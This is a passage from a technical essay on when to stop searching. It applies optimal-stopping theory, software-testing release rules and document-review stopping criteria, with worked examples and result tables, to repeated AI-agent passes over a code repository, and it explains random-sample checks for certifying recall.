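Chow and Robbins (1961) identified a class of problems, called monotone, in which this can't happen. A problem is monotone if, once the one-step rule says to stop, it would go on saying so at every later stage, whatever the search turned up. The proof works backwards from the last pass the owner could run:

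1. Suppose the rule says to stop now. By assumption, it would also say to stop just before the last possible pass, so stopping is best at that point.
2. One pass earlier, the owner knows that continuing means running one pass and then stopping. The rule has already compared that with stopping at once, and stopping wins again.
3. The same argument applies to each earlier pass, back to the present.

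The result also holds when there is no maximum number of passes, if the total value of the finds has a finite expected limit and the running cost never falls. A finite repository meets the first condition.

Repeated passes by the same agent look monotone, since each one leaves less to find. But the owner doesn't know how much there was to begin with, and a good pass can raise the estimate. Ferguson (1994), in *A Poisson Fishing Model*, shows how much depends on what the searcher believes about the total. Three cases use the same lake, with a constant cost of time:

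- If the number of fish is known, and each has the same constant chance of being caught at any moment, the best plan is to stop when few enough fish remain.
- If the number follows a Poisson distribution with a known average, the best plan is to stop at a fixed time, whatever the catch. Under that distribution, the number already caught says nothing about the number left.
- If the average is itself uncertain and follows a gamma distribution, every catch raises the expected number left. The problem is then not monotone, and the one-step rule can stop too early.

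An audit of an unfamiliar repository resembles the third case, as does a pass with new instructions. Suppose such a pass has a 90% chance of finding nothing and a 10% chance of finding ten calls of a kind that earlier passes missed, in which case a second pass could find 30 more. The first pass alone returns an average of 0.1 × 10 × $22 = $22, well short of its $60 cost. But if it succeeds, the owner can run the second pass for a net gain of 30 × $22 − $60 = $600. A 10% chance of that gain adds 0.1 × $600 = $60, which raises the first pass's average return to $82, so it is worth running.

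Calculating the best plan exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of possible passes grows. If each of 20 passes could end in ten ways, there would be 10²⁰ possible histories to evaluate. A simpler safeguard is to compare stopping now with the best fixed number of further passes, such as two, five or ten. This gives the right answer in the example with payoffs of 1, 0 and 2. However, it leaves out the value of being able to quit after a bad result, so the owner has to add that separately. That option accounted for most of the value of the pass with new instructions.

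### Four rules built for this problem

Okumoto and Goel (1980) set a release date for software by minimizing the total expected cost. They assume the exponential curve, on which testers find new faults at the rate ab·e^(−bt). If testing costs f per unit of time, and finding a fault before release rather than after it saves c, testing should stop when the rate falls to f/c. That happens at

t = (1/b) ln(abc/f)

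With the audit's fitted values, f = $60 and c = $22, t is about 4.5 passes. A developer who must also meet a reliability target tests until the cost-optimal date or the date the target is met, whichever is later. Soyer (2010), in *Software Reliability*, notes that this and other early approaches were not formal decision theory. In particular, the formula treats a and b as known, although the audit's estimate of a rose with every pass.

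Dalal and Mallows (1988) treat the number of bugs as unknown and update their view of it as testers find more. They assume that each bug takes a random time to find, independently of the others, and that the distribution of those times is known. When the times are exponential with rate μ, and there are many bugs, the rule is to stop as soon as the number found, k, satisfies

k ≤ (f/c) × (e^(μt) − 1)/μ

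This is the one-step rule for continuous time. The estimated number of bugs left is k/(e^(μt) − 1), so testers find μ times that many per day. Under the formula, they stop when a day's finds are worth less than a day's testing costs.

*When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016), a note that shares its title with their paper, applies the rule to a simulated program with 1,250 bugs. In the simulation, finding a bug before release saves the equivalent of a fifth of a day's testing. The rule stops after 82 days, with 989 bugs found and an estimated 261 left, which matches the true number. Leaving about a fifth of the bugs is the right decision at that value. If each bug were worth a full day of testing, the rule would continue for roughly twice as long, until about 52 were left. The simulation drew its detection times from the same distribution that the rule assumes, so it shows that the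 rule works as designed but doesn't show that real bugs follow that distribution.

Rasmussen and Starr (1979) studied when to stop searching for new species. In their model, a searcher makes one random observation at a time, each species has a fixed chance of turning up, and each additional species is worth no more than the one before. Ferguson explains that the one-step rule is optimal under these assumptions. The searcher stops when the chance that the next observation is a new species, multiplied by the value of that species, is no more than the cost of the observation. Because the searcher doesn't know that chance, Rasmussen and Starr use Turing's estimate, the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. In their calculations, the rule using this estimate did nearly as well as the rule using the true chance.

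In the audit, a report costs about $1.92 (roughly $60/31) and a new finding is worth $22, so the owner should stop when singletons, now 13% of reports, fall below 8.7%. But an agent delivers its reports in batches, and Ferguson mentions that Banerjee and Sinha (1985) later extended the rule to batches.

Gotelli, Chao and colleagues used the rule to decide when to stop looking for the ivory-billed woodpecker, which may be extinct. *When Should You Stop Looking for a Possibly-Extinct Species?* explains that finding the bird is worth so much more than an observation costs that the threshold is close to zero, so in practice the search continues until no singletons (species seen only once) are left. A sweep for a catastrophic flaw would have the same threshold, but near-identical passes can eliminate singletons by repeating the same findings while still missing the flaw.

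Yang and Chao (1995) compared stopping rules by simulation in *Reliability-estimation and stopping-rules for software testing, based on repeated appearances of bugs*. They considered stopping either when the program is reliable enough or when further gains no longer justify the cost. Their study of the optimal cost-based rule led them to propose two rules that use the number of times each bug has reappeared. These two rules were more stable than the others across many kinds of programs. The rule of Dalal and Mallows and one-step rules based on the exponential and logarithmic curves worked well for programs with many bugs that each appear very rarely.

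That comparison is a reason to keep a full record of repeats, since an owner seldom knows in advance what kind of program the repository is. A sweep that only reports findings produces repeats without extra work, whereas a tester who fixes each bug on sight may have none to count.

### Rules for finding the single best item

The secretary problem, one of the best-known stopping problems, doesn't fit a request to find every instance. In it, an employer interviews candidates in random order, must accept or reject each one immediately, and wants the greatest chance of hiring the best. With ten candidates, the employer should reject the first three and then take the next one who is better than all the earlier ones. With many candidates, the employer should reject about the first 37% before applying the same test. An agent that followed this rule on 400 files would read 147 of them, then stop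 at the next file with a worse flaw than any so far, leaving the rest unread.

Weitzman's Pandora's box problem allows the searcher to go back to earlier finds. Each box costs something to open and holds a prize of unknown size, but the searcher keeps only the best prize. Each box has a reservation price z, defined by

cost of opening = expected amount by which the prize exceeds z, counting zero when it doesn't

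The searcher opens boxes in order of reservation price and stops when the best prize so far is above the reservation price of every unopened box.

Suppose a box costs $60 to open and has an even chance of holding $200 or nothing. Its reservation price is $80, because half of the $120 difference between $200 and $80 is $60. A searcher who already has a $100 prize should leave the box closed, since a $200 prize would replace the $100 one and the average gain would be only $50. In a sweep, the owner keeps both prizes, so the box adds $100 on average and is worth opening whatever the search has already found.

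Weitzman's rule suits the shopping agents in *CAVEAT*, but in a sweep it would let a good early find end the search too soon.

### Moving between parts of a codebase

When the budget is too small to search everything thoroughly, another pass also leaves less for searching elsewhere. Charnov's marginal value theorem (1976) covers a similar choice for animals that feed in separate patches. An animal depletes a patch as it eats, and traveling to the next one takes time. To get the most food per hour, it should leave when its rate of intake in the patch falls to the best long-run average for the whole area, including travel time.

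For an agent, a patch is a part of the codebase, and travel is the work of building that part and reading its documentation. Suppose a codebase has many similar parts, setting up in each costs $30, and each pass over a part costs $10:

| Passes over each part | Findings in each part | Cost of each part | Findings per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | $40 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 12 | $50 | 24.0 |
| 3 | 14 | $60 | 23.3 |
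| 4 | 15 | $70 | 21.4 |

The agent should move on after two passes. A third pass would bring two findings for $10, or 20 per $100, which is below the 24 per $100 it can average by moving on. If setup cost $100 instead, three passes would be best, so an agent should make more passes over parts where setup is expensive.

At $22 per finding, the third and fourth passes still return more than they cost, so an owner who can afford to search every part should run them too. The theorem applies when the budget is too small to search every part.

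In a real search, some parts have more to find than others, and an agent learns how much a part has by searching it. As in the third case of Ferguson's lake, several finds in a directory suggest that more are there. An agent with a fixed limit of two passes would leave such a directory too soon.

The theorem also assumes diminishing returns. Ferguson describes work by the statistician Richard Green on birds that search systematically and avoid covering the same ground twice. Such a bird finds prey at a steady rate until it has covered the whole patch. The same applies to an agent reading a directory for the first time, so one file with no findings is a poor reason to leave. The case for moving on is stronger once the agent has read every file and would be rereading them.

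### When the value of a miss is unknown or unequal

Few owners could say that a true finding is worth $40. They can instead work out the break-even value, at which the pass exactly pays for itself:

value = (checking cost + pass cost / expected new findings) / share of findings that are true

The sixth pass breaks even if a true finding is worth about $31 when the owner expects 4 new findings, or about $61 when the owner expects 1.5. An owner who is sure a true finding is worth more than $61 should run the pass under either forecast, and one who is sure it is worth less than $31 should stop. The owner needs a more exact estimate only if the value could fall between $31 and $61.

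The decision is harder when findings differ in value. Suppose most true findings are worth $40 but a severe one is worth $5,000. If 2% of true findings are severe, the average new finding is worth about $101 after checking, and even 1.5 of them justify the sixth pass. But the share of severe findings is hard to estimate. If one of the audit's 48 true findings is severe, a 95% interval for the share runs from 0.05% to 11%. Under the exponential forecast, the pass could then be worth anywhere from $37 to more than $700.

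The owner can still divide findings into severity classes, multiply the expected number in each class by the value of one such finding, and add the results. *Optimal strategies for discovering new species in continuous time* (Alsmeyer and Irle, 1989) extends Rasmussen and Starr's rule by giving each species its own reward. *Estimating Software Reliability Using Size-biased Modelling* (2022) gives each bug a size and stops when the estimated total size of the undetected bugs falls below a threshold.

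When a class has too few finds to estimate, the owner can calculate a break-even probability. Under the exponential forecast, the ordinary findings from the sixth pass are worth $26 less than the pass costs. A severe finding is worth $4,960 more than an ordinary one, so the pass is worth running if its chance of catching a severe flaw is above about 1 in 190. The owner may not know the exact chance but may well be able to judge whether it is above that threshold.

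Severity can also make the one-step rule stop too early. Ferguson points out that the rule remains optimal if larger items are easier to find, as with oil deposits, where explorers tend to find the largest first. But if the most serious flaws are the subtle ones, the average value of a find rises as the search goes on. The rule is still safe if the number of finds falls faster than their value rises. Otherwise, it can end the search during a run of minor findings, before the severe ones turn up. An agent can avoid working through the minor findings first by running a separate pass aimed only at severe flaws, with its own instructions and its own estimate.

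### Cheap passes and expensive checking

Agents are making passes cheaper, but a person's time costs as much as before. If a pass over the invented repository cost $1 instead of $60, it would pay for itself with only 0.05 new findings. It would then be worth making 12 passes in all under the exponential curve and about 450 under the logarithmic curve. Both figures assume that the share of new findings that are true stays at 80%, which is unlikely over hundreds of passes.

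The expected gain from a pass is

n(pv − h) − c

where n is the expected number of new findings, p is the share of them that are true, v is the value of a true one, h is the cost of checking one, and c is the cost of the pass. With checking at $10 and a value of $40, the part in parentheses is negative when fewer than a quarter of new findings are true. Beyond that point, even a free pass loses money if someone checks everything it reports, and a pass with more findings loses more.

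The owner should therefore track p for new findings only. If 48 of the audit's 60 findings are true, the overall rate is 80%, which would not look alarming even if only one of the last four findings were true. Four findings are too few to estimate p, so the owner would have to combine the new findings from several recent passes.

In the audits by Paina and colleagues, an eleventh run with GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about $15 and add about 275 findings, but checking those findings at $10 each would cost about $2,750. The cost of removing duplicates also belongs in c.

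Automatic checks, such as the proof-of-concept filter by Zhao and colleagues, can lower h, but that filter also discarded about a third of the true reports. An owner who uses such a filter has to count only the true findings it keeps, so the filter lowers the value of the pass as well as its cost.

Sometimes the limit is the reviewers' time rather than money. A true finding is worth $40 only if someone will act on it. If reviewers can check 100 findings a week and 400 are already waiting, the results of another pass will sit in the queue for a month. The pass is worth running now only if it is likely to find something that should be reviewed before those 400.

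## Stopping rules tested in document review

The owner of a repository rarely finds out whether an audit stopped at the right time, because nobody has a full list of what there was to find. Document reviewers also have to decide when to stop, but they can test their stopping rules on collections where people have already labelled every document.

The rules come from technology-assisted review, in which a person searches a large collection with the help of a classifier, a program that estimates how likely each document is to be relevant. A common version works like this:

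1. The person gives the classifier at least one relevant document to learn from.
2. The classifier ranks the unread documents, with the likeliest first.
3. The person reads a batch from the top and labels each document relevant or irrelevant.
4. The classifier learns from the new labels and ranks the rest again.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until a stopping rule ends the review or no documents are left.

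Lawyers use this method to find documents they must hand over to the other side. Medical researchers use it for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. Both usually aim for a target recall, such as finding 70% or 95% of the relevant documents.

Researchers test a stopping rule by replaying a labeled review, using the existing labels in place of a person's judgments. Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues (2024), in *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review*, replayed 94 systematic reviews 30 times each, with different starting documents. Most of the collections held a few thousand documents, of which about 2% were relevant. With AutoTAR, a leading ranking method, the simulated reviewer had to read 22% of the documents on average to find 95% of the relevant ones, and nearly twice as many, 42%, to find them all.

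*A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compares search systems using cutoffs based on the true number of relevant documents. A perfect rule would stop at exactly those cutoffs, but the paper notes that they can't be used as stopping rules because a real searcher doesn't know that number.

### Counting misses and watching the curve

The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of irrelevant documents in a row, often 50 or 200. The fewer relevant documents are left, the more likely this rule is to miss them. Suppose 5,000 documents are unread and the ranking no longer helps, so the relevant ones are scattered at random. If 100 are relevant, the chance that the next 200 documents are all irrelevant is under 2%. If only 10 are relevant, that chance is 66%, and the chance that the next 50 are all irrelevant is 90%.

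Another simple rule is to read a fixed share of the collection, such as half. The reviewer knows in advance how many documents to read, but the rule doesn't adjust for how hard the search is. A variant stops after 2,399 documents plus 1.2 for every relevant document found. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) traces the 2,399 to the size of a random sample that lawyers used for a different purpose, checking the documents a search had left out. This variant can't end a review early if the collection has fewer than 2,399 documents.

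Some reviewers stop when a batch contains too few relevant documents. In one version, the review ends when a batch of 200 documents has 20 or fewer relevant ones. If the whole collection contains only 20 relevant documents, this rule always ends the review after the first batch.

The knee rule uses the gain curve, which plots the number of relevant documents found against the number read. The curve usually rises steeply and then flattens. To find the bend, or knee, draw a straight line from the start of the curve to its current end and take the point on the curve farthest from that line. Then compare the slopes on either side:

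ratio = (Rᵢ / i) ÷ ((Rₛ − Rᵢ + 1) / (s − i))

Here s is the number of documents read so far, i is the number read at the knee, and Rₛ and Rᵢ are the numbers of relevant documents found by those points. The review stops when s is at least 1,000 and the ratio is at least 156 − Rₛ, or 6 once the review has found 150 relevant documents.

Suppose a reviewer finds relevant documents at a steady rate among the first 600 and none after that. If the reviewer found 160, the rule stops the review at 1,000 documents, the earliest point it allows. If the reviewer found 16, the ratio must reach 140 before the review can stop, which happens at 5,850 documents. Many of the collections in the experiment by Bron and colleagues are smaller than that.

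The budget rule adapts the knee rule to collections with few relevant documents. It requires a ratio of only 6, but the reviewer must also have read at least 10C/Rₛ documents, where C is the size of the collection. With 16 finds in a collection of 5,000, the minimum is 3,125 documents. The rule also stops any review that has covered 75% of the collection.

### Rules that estimate recall

None of those rules lets the reviewer choose a recall target. Yang and colleagues proposed two that do, Quant and QuantCI. Both use the probabilities that the classifier has already assigned:

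estimated recall = sum of probabilities for read documents / sum of probabilities for all documents

If the probabilities add up to 90 for the read documents and 10 for the unread ones, the estimate is 90%. The rule uses the classifier's figure for the read documents even though the reviewer knows how many of them are relevant. If the classifier's probabilities are generally too high, the error affects both the numerator and the denominator and partly cancels.

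Quant stops when the estimate reaches the target. QuantCI waits until the estimate minus two standard deviations reaches it. With V₁ and V₂ as the sums of p(1 − p) over the read and unread documents, and A and B as the sums of their probabilities, the approximate variance is

V₁/(A + B)² + A²(V₁ + V₂)/(A + B)⁴

If V₁ is 9 and V₂ is 8 in the example, the standard deviation is about 4.8 percentage points. QuantCI then uses a recall of 80%, so it would stop if the target were 80% but not if it were 90%.

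Bron and colleagues instead adapted Chao's estimator, the lower bound based on items found once or twice. They used five searchers: four classifiers of different types and one that picks documents at random. The system chooses one searcher at a time to propose a document. If another searcher has already proposed it, the system reuses the existing label instead of asking the person again, so overlap between searchers adds no reading.

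In one collection with 120 relevant documents among 2,481, the reviewer had found 92 after 500 decisions. Of those 92, 40 had been found by exactly one searcher and 33 by exactly two. The estimated total is 92 + 40²/(2 × 33), or about 116, with a 95% interval from 103 to 145. (This formula omits a small correction for the number of searches.) An "optimistic" rule divides the 92 found by the estimate of 116, which gives an estimated recall of 79%. A "conservative" rule divides by the interval's upper limit of 145, which gives 63%.

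Stevenson and Bin-Hezam (2023), in *Stopping Methods for Technology Assisted Reviews based on Point Processes*, fit a curve to the rate of relevant documents as the reviewer moves down a ranking. A point process is a statistical model of events scattered along a line, which here are the relevant documents. Their rule has five steps:

1. Read the top 2.5% of the ranking.
2. Estimate the chance that a document at each rank is relevant by averaging over neighboring ranks.
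3. If there are enough finds, fit a falling curve to those chances and check that it fits well.
4. Add up the curve over the unread ranks. The result is the expected number of relevant documents left. Treat the true number as a Poisson count with that average, and take a value that it will exceed only 5% of the time.
5. Stop if the finds so far reach the target share of the finds plus that value. Otherwise, read another 2.5% and repeat.

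Suppose the reviewer has found 145 relevant documents and the curve predicts 5.4 more. A Poisson count with a mean of 5.4 is at most 9 in 95% of cases, so the rule uses 145 + 9 = 154 as the total. The review can stop if the target is to find 90% of the relevant documents, which requires 139, but it continues if the target is 95%, which requires 147.

### How often the rules reached the target

The table shows results from the 94 systematic reviews. Only Quant and the Chao rules had a target, which was 95%.

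| Rule | Documents read | Average recall | Runs with at least 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 irrelevant in a row | 41% | 98% | 89% |
| 400 irrelevant in a row | 52% | 99% | 96% |
| Half the collection | 53% | 99% | 95% |
| Knee | 82% | 99% | 93% |
| Budget | 35% | 97% | 76% |
| Quant | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| QuantCI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chao, optimistic | 23% | 84% | 10% |
| Chao, conservative | 40% | 96% | 70% |

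Stopping after 200 irrelevant documents did better than the conservative Chao rule for about the same amount of reading. The Chao rule was at a disadvantage because its five searchers rank documents less efficiently than AutoTAR. Even with perfect stopping, they needed 33% of the documents to reach 95% recall, compared with 22% for AutoTAR. The optimistic Chao rule usually stopped too soon, as expected, because the Chao estimate is only a minimum.

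Yang and colleagues tested stopping rules on about 160,000 news articles, simulating 450 searches on 45 topics. They compared the cost of each search with the minimum cost of reaching its target. If a search stopped too soon, they added the cost of reading further down the ranking until it reached the target. QuantCI was among the best rules, although it never stopped a review before the end. For a 70% target, QuantCI and the knee rule each cost 2.4 times the minimum, and the batch rule cost 13.7 times. For a 10% target, QuantCI cost 6 times the minimum, and the knee rule, which can't adjust to a lower target, cost 22 times.

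Quant depends on the classifier's probabilities being accurate. If the classifier gives each of 3,000 irrelevant documents a 2% chance of being relevant, the rule counts 60 relevant documents that don't exist. On the news articles, Quant tended to stop too late on easy topics and too early on hard ones.

The knee rule's results depend heavily on its settings. In a 2026 comparison on medical reviews, the version described above required reading 92% of the documents. A version that stopped at a fixed ratio of 2 required reading 25% and reached 91% recall.

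The ranking of the rules also depends on the scoring method. A rule that never stops always meets its target, so Yang and colleagues penalized searches for overshooting as well as for falling short. An owner who cares only about misses would rank the rules differently.

For the point-process rule, the choice of curve made the biggest difference. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam tried a hyperbolic curve and a power law, which falls more slowly in the long run. These are the results for a 90% target:

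| Collection | Read by a perfect rule | Hyperbolic: read | Hyperbolic: topics that met target | Power law: read | Power law: topics that met target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reviews, 2017 | 6% | 15% | 90% | 28% | 100% |
| Medical reviews, 2018 | 7% | 14% | 83% | 29% | 100% |
| Medical reviews, 2019 | 7% | 21% | 97% | 28% | 100% |
| Emails of a Florida governor | 0.5% | 3.5% | 100% | 6% | 100% |
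| Emails and attachments from Enron | 4% | 4% | 50% | 43% | 100% |

The Enron set has only two topics, so its 50% means one topic out of two. The medical sets have about 30 topics each, and the governor's emails have 34. In the Enron topic that failed, most of the relevant documents came early and the rest were spread over a long tail. The hyperbolic curve fitted the early part but missed the tail, so the rule stopped after the first 2.5% of the documents, with about 74% recall.

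### Rare items, clusters and poor rankings

These tests include few searches for very rare items. Bron and colleagues left out collections with fewer than ten relevant documents, partly because their method needs five to start. In the 2017 medical reviews, six of the 30 topics had ten or fewer. The point-process rule led to too much reading on those topics because it can't stop a search before a minimum number of finds. The knee rule also tends to stop too late when finds are few, while rules that stop after a run of irrelevant documents or a batch with few relevant ones tend to stop too early.

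Relevant documents can also form distinct clusters. Suppose a lawyer wants every email about a project, and 90 use its official name while 10 use a private nickname. A classifier trained on the first group may rank the second far down. After reading the 90, the reviewer may face hundreds of irrelevant emails before the next relevant one. Stopping rules based on a run of misses, a knee or a fitted curve would all end the search before then. Using several classifiers may not help if they all rely on the same words, although a searcher that picks emails at random can still find the nickname.

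The closest test of this is the three 2017 medical topics on which the hyperbolic curve missed its target. In each, a long run of irrelevant documents came before the last relevant ones. The same could happen in an audit if an agent learned to look for unsafe database queries and the remaining problems were in shell commands.

A stopping rule's reliability also depends on the quality of the ranking, so a rule that is safe with one searcher can be unsafe with another. Stevenson and Bin-Hezam applied their rule to 40 rankings that other research groups had submitted for the 2017 and 2018 medical reviews, some of them deliberately basic. The hyperbolic version met a 90% target in only 35% of cases for 2017 and 25% for 2018. The power-law version met it in 84% and 76%, but required reading more than two-thirds of the documents.

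### Stopping when the evidence is enough

Some searchers need an answer to a question more than a complete list. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) proposes stopping when the documents read so far are enough to make a decision. It uses 135 questions about medical tests, such as whether a test detects more than 75% of people who have a disease.

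Their better rule updates the pooled estimate after each relevant study and stops once the whole 95% confidence interval is above or below 75%. The other stops when every estimate so far has stayed on one side of 75%, outside a margin that narrows as studies accumulate. The table compares them with the knee rule at a fixed ratio of 2:

| Rule | Same decision as with all the evidence | Documents read | Recall |
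|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval | 93% | 26% | 42% |
| Narrowing margin | 81% | 7% | 18% |
| Knee, ratio of 2 | 98% | 25% | 91% |

On this question, the knee rule was right more often for the same amount of reading. On a second question, about false positives, the confidence-interval rule saved more reading. It required 15% of the documents, and its results matched the full evidence 97% of the time. The knee rule again required 25%, and its results matched 99% of the time.

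The main advantage of the confidence-interval rule, which the averages don't show, is that it better distinguishes questions the evidence can settle from those it can't. In 22% of the questions about detection, the interval never cleared 75%, so the search went through every document. In the rest, it skipped about 95% of the documents. But the rule checks the interval after every study, which makes the interval more likely to pass the threshold too early by chance.

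Fletcher and Stevenson's *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) adds the cost of reading. Its rule is to read the next document only if

chance that it has useful evidence × value of knowing the truth > cost of reading it

The value of knowing the truth is how much better the decision would be, on average, if the searcher had no doubt left. One test concerned patents, where a single earlier document describing an invention is enough to rule out a patent on it, so finding more adds nothing. In the most cautious setting, the rule stopped the search after an average of 3.4 documents and led to the right decision 89% of the time. A rule with a recall target stopped it after 2,148 and always led to the right decision.

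Fletcher and Stevenson's rule had the higher net value because they set the cost of reading one document at a thousandth of the total stakes. If reading had cost a hundredth as much, the two stopping points would have been about equally good. Agents make reading much cheaper, so the case for stopping after three documents may not hold for them.

This aim suits an audit that has to settle a yes-or-no question. If one severe vulnerability is enough to block a software release, the agent can stop once someone confirms one. Similarly, if a few serious defects would rule out a library that a company is considering, the agent can stop once that many are confirmed.

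Approving the release is harder, because finding nothing is strong evidence only if the search was good. Suppose the owner puts the chance of a severe hole at 50%, and the agent would find it 60% of the time if there is one. After a clean audit, the chance of a hole is still 0.2/0.7, or 29%.

The aim does not suit a sweep in which someone must act on every instance. Finding 42% of the unsafe calls may prove that a repository is badly written, but the owner can't fix the other 58% without knowing where they are. A lawyer who has to hand over all relevant emails has the same problem.

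### Language models as reviewers

Language models can now do the labelling that these experiments assign to a person. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) examines a law firm's case study that reported 88% recall for a generative AI tool and 64% for an older machine-learning tool. Cormack and Grossman argue that the figures are not comparable, because the tools had different objectives, reviewers disagreed about which documents were relevant, and each tool balanced recall against precision and cost differently. After accounting for these differences, they found the AI tool comparable to manual review. They also found established active-learning methods highly effective, and more efficient, after training on only 2,000 labels from first-pass reviewers.

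Agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee that they are right. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), four screening workflows all rejected the same 209 of 1,131 records. A later run with GPT-5.4 kept 13 of those. On a second look, 11 clearly didn't belong, but two deserved a full reading. A stopping-rule test that used the four workflows' agreement as its answer key would have counted those two as irrelevant without anyone having checked.

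Stevenson and Bin-Hezam point out that work on stopping rules generally assumes reliable labels. Even a small error rate can disrupt a simple rule, such as stopping after 200 documents in a row are labeled irrelevant. If an agent wrongly flags 2% of irrelevant documents as relevant, it will read about 2,800 irrelevant documents on average before it reaches such a run. It will reach the run too soon if it never recognizes one kind of relevant document.

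### Using the rules with an agent

These rules determine how much of a collection to read. They count every relevant document as found once someone has read it, so they don't account for instances that an agent reads but fails to recognize.

The stopping rules also need a fixed collection. The 400 files in the invented audit qualify if the question is whether each file contains an unsafe call, but the agent might as well read all of them. The rules are more useful for collections such as the largest one in *MExAS*, where reading everything with a strong model is expensive.

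For such a collection, the harness needs to supply the ranking. It could have a cheap model score every document, give the documents to the stronger agent in order of score, and apply the stopping rule itself. An agent that works through folders alphabetically has no such ranking, so a run of 200 clean files may mean only that it has reached a well-written folder. A knee in its gain curve may likewise appear because the agent has finished a badly written one.

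Bron and colleagues' method of sharing labels would also work for agents. Several agents could propose suspicious files, and the harness would record which agents proposed each one. A person would check each file only once, and the owner could still see how much the searches overlapped.

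## Checking a finished search with a random sample

After the search ends, someone draws a random sample of the items the agent did not report and examines them for misses. This check sample can reveal instances that the agent read but wrongly dismissed. Lawyers do the same with the documents that a search left out, and they call the share of those documents that are relevant "elusion".

The sample has to come from the unreported items. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two collections with the same reported items. In one collection, none of the unreported items is an instance, and in the other, all of them are. Someone who examines only the reported items sees the same evidence in both cases, so they can't rule out that every unreported item is an instance. Overlap and growth estimates avoid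 this problem only by making assumptions about the items nobody found.

Drawing a check sample takes four steps:

1. Finish the search and freeze the list of findings.
2. List every item the agent could have reported but didn't, such as every call that takes outside input.
3. Have a program pick items from that list at random. A model's idea of a random choice may favor some items.
4. Examine each one, without looking at the agent's reasons for leaving it out.

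### From a clean sample to a minimum recall

Suppose an agent has found 400 true instances and left 10,000 items unreported. The owner checks 300 of the 10,000 and finds no misses. If a share p of the unreported items were instances, the chance of such a clean sample would be about (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%

A miss rate above about 1% would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time, so the owner can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that. This means at most about 100 instances are missing, and recall is at least about 400/500, or 80%. The rule of three gives a quick approximation of the highest plausible miss rate by dividing 3 by the number of clean items in the sample.

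The 100 is an upper limit. The true number of misses could be zero, and a clean sample of 300 can't distinguish zero from 20. A few misses in the sample weaken the result considerably:

| Misses in the sample of 300 | Most that the search could have missed | Minimum recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 80% |
| 1 | 157 | 72% |
| 2 | 208 | 66% |

The calculation also requires that all 400 findings are true. If nobody has checked them all, the owner needs a second sample, drawn from the reported items. In an example by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. A sample of 500 selected sentences contains 100 relevant ones, so the filter has caught at least 4,983 relevant sentences. A sample of 300 from the other 70,000 contains none, so the filter has missed at most 853. Recall is therefore at least 4,983/5,836, or 85%. Each limit holds with 97.5% confidence, so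 both hold with at least 95% confidence.

A check sample can also help choose between the conflicting estimates for the invented audit. Suppose the repository has 2,000 calls, of which the five passes reported 60. If 300 calls drawn at random from the other 1,940 all turn out to be safe, at most 17 unsafe calls remain. That is far below the 158 implied by the model with a pool of 218 findings, but compatible with the exponential curve's 3.5 and Chao's minimum of 13. The sample could also reveal calls that the agent would never report, such as the 40 calls through an in-house function in the earlier example. The chance of the sample missing all 40 would be about 1 in 900.

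### Why rare instances are expensive to rule out

The same clean sample gives a much weaker result when instances are rare. If the agent had found only 40 instances, up to 100 misses would mean a recall as low as 29%. To guarantee 80% again, the owner would have to show that at most 10 are missing:

| True instances found | Misses allowed for 80% recall | Clean items needed, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
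| 400 | 100 | 290 |
| 40 | 10 | 2,380 |
| 4 | 1 | 7,760 |

To rule out m misses among N items with 95% confidence, the owner needs to check a random sample of about 3N/m items and find no misses. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do much better without further assumptions, even if it uses the results of earlier checks to choose each item. Any method with 95% confidence that always passes a perfect search must check at least 0.95N/m items on average, so a better method could reduce the number of checks by at most about two-thirds.

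But the owner can reduce N. If a program can prove that 8,000 of the 10,000 items are harmless, for example because those calls take only fixed text, the sample can come from the other 2,000. A clean sample of 300 then leaves at most 20 misses, and with 40 instances found, recall is at least 67% instead of 29%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also describe dividing the unreported items into groups, sampling more from the groups most likely to contain misses, and calculating a separate limit for each group.

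Fletcher and Stevenson object that rules that certify recall ignore what the certification costs. If each check costs $10, as assumed earlier for checking a finding, a sample of 300 would cost $3,000, the same as 50 more passes at $60 each. Unlike a clean sample, those passes could find more unsafe calls. The sample is worth paying for when someone needs evidence of completeness, or when its result could change the decision to stop.

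### Testing a recall target

Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, turned the check sample into a stopping rule. The reviewer chooses a recall target and a confidence level, then searches with the help of a classifier until it seems time to stop. From then on, the reviewer reads the remaining documents in random order. If the search found F relevant documents and the sample has added k more, the smallest number of relevant documents that could have remained before sampling if recall is still below the target t is

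K = ⌊(F + k)/t − F + 1⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. The test calculates the chance of drawing k or fewer relevant documents if K had remained. This chance comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. If it is below 5%, the reviewer can stop with 95% confidence that the target has been met.

With 400 found, a target of 80% and no misses in the sample, K is 101. The chance of a clean sample of 300 from 10,000 items is 4.5%, so the search passes. With one miss, K is 102 and the chance of drawing at most one is 18%, so the search fails. To pass with one miss, the search would need a sample of 455.

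Callaghan and Müller-Hansen tried the method on 21 collections from past reviews, with 100 runs on each and a target of 95% recall. It missed the target in 3.3% of runs and saved 15% of the reading on average. Stopping after 50 irrelevant documents in a row saved 41% but missed the target in 39% of runs.

The test again required a large sample because relevant documents were rare. One collection had 47 relevant documents among 5,999. When the reviewer had found 45 of them, 5,029 documents were left, and the test had to rule out that three or more of those were relevant. That would require a random sample of about 3,200 documents, even if none of them were relevant.

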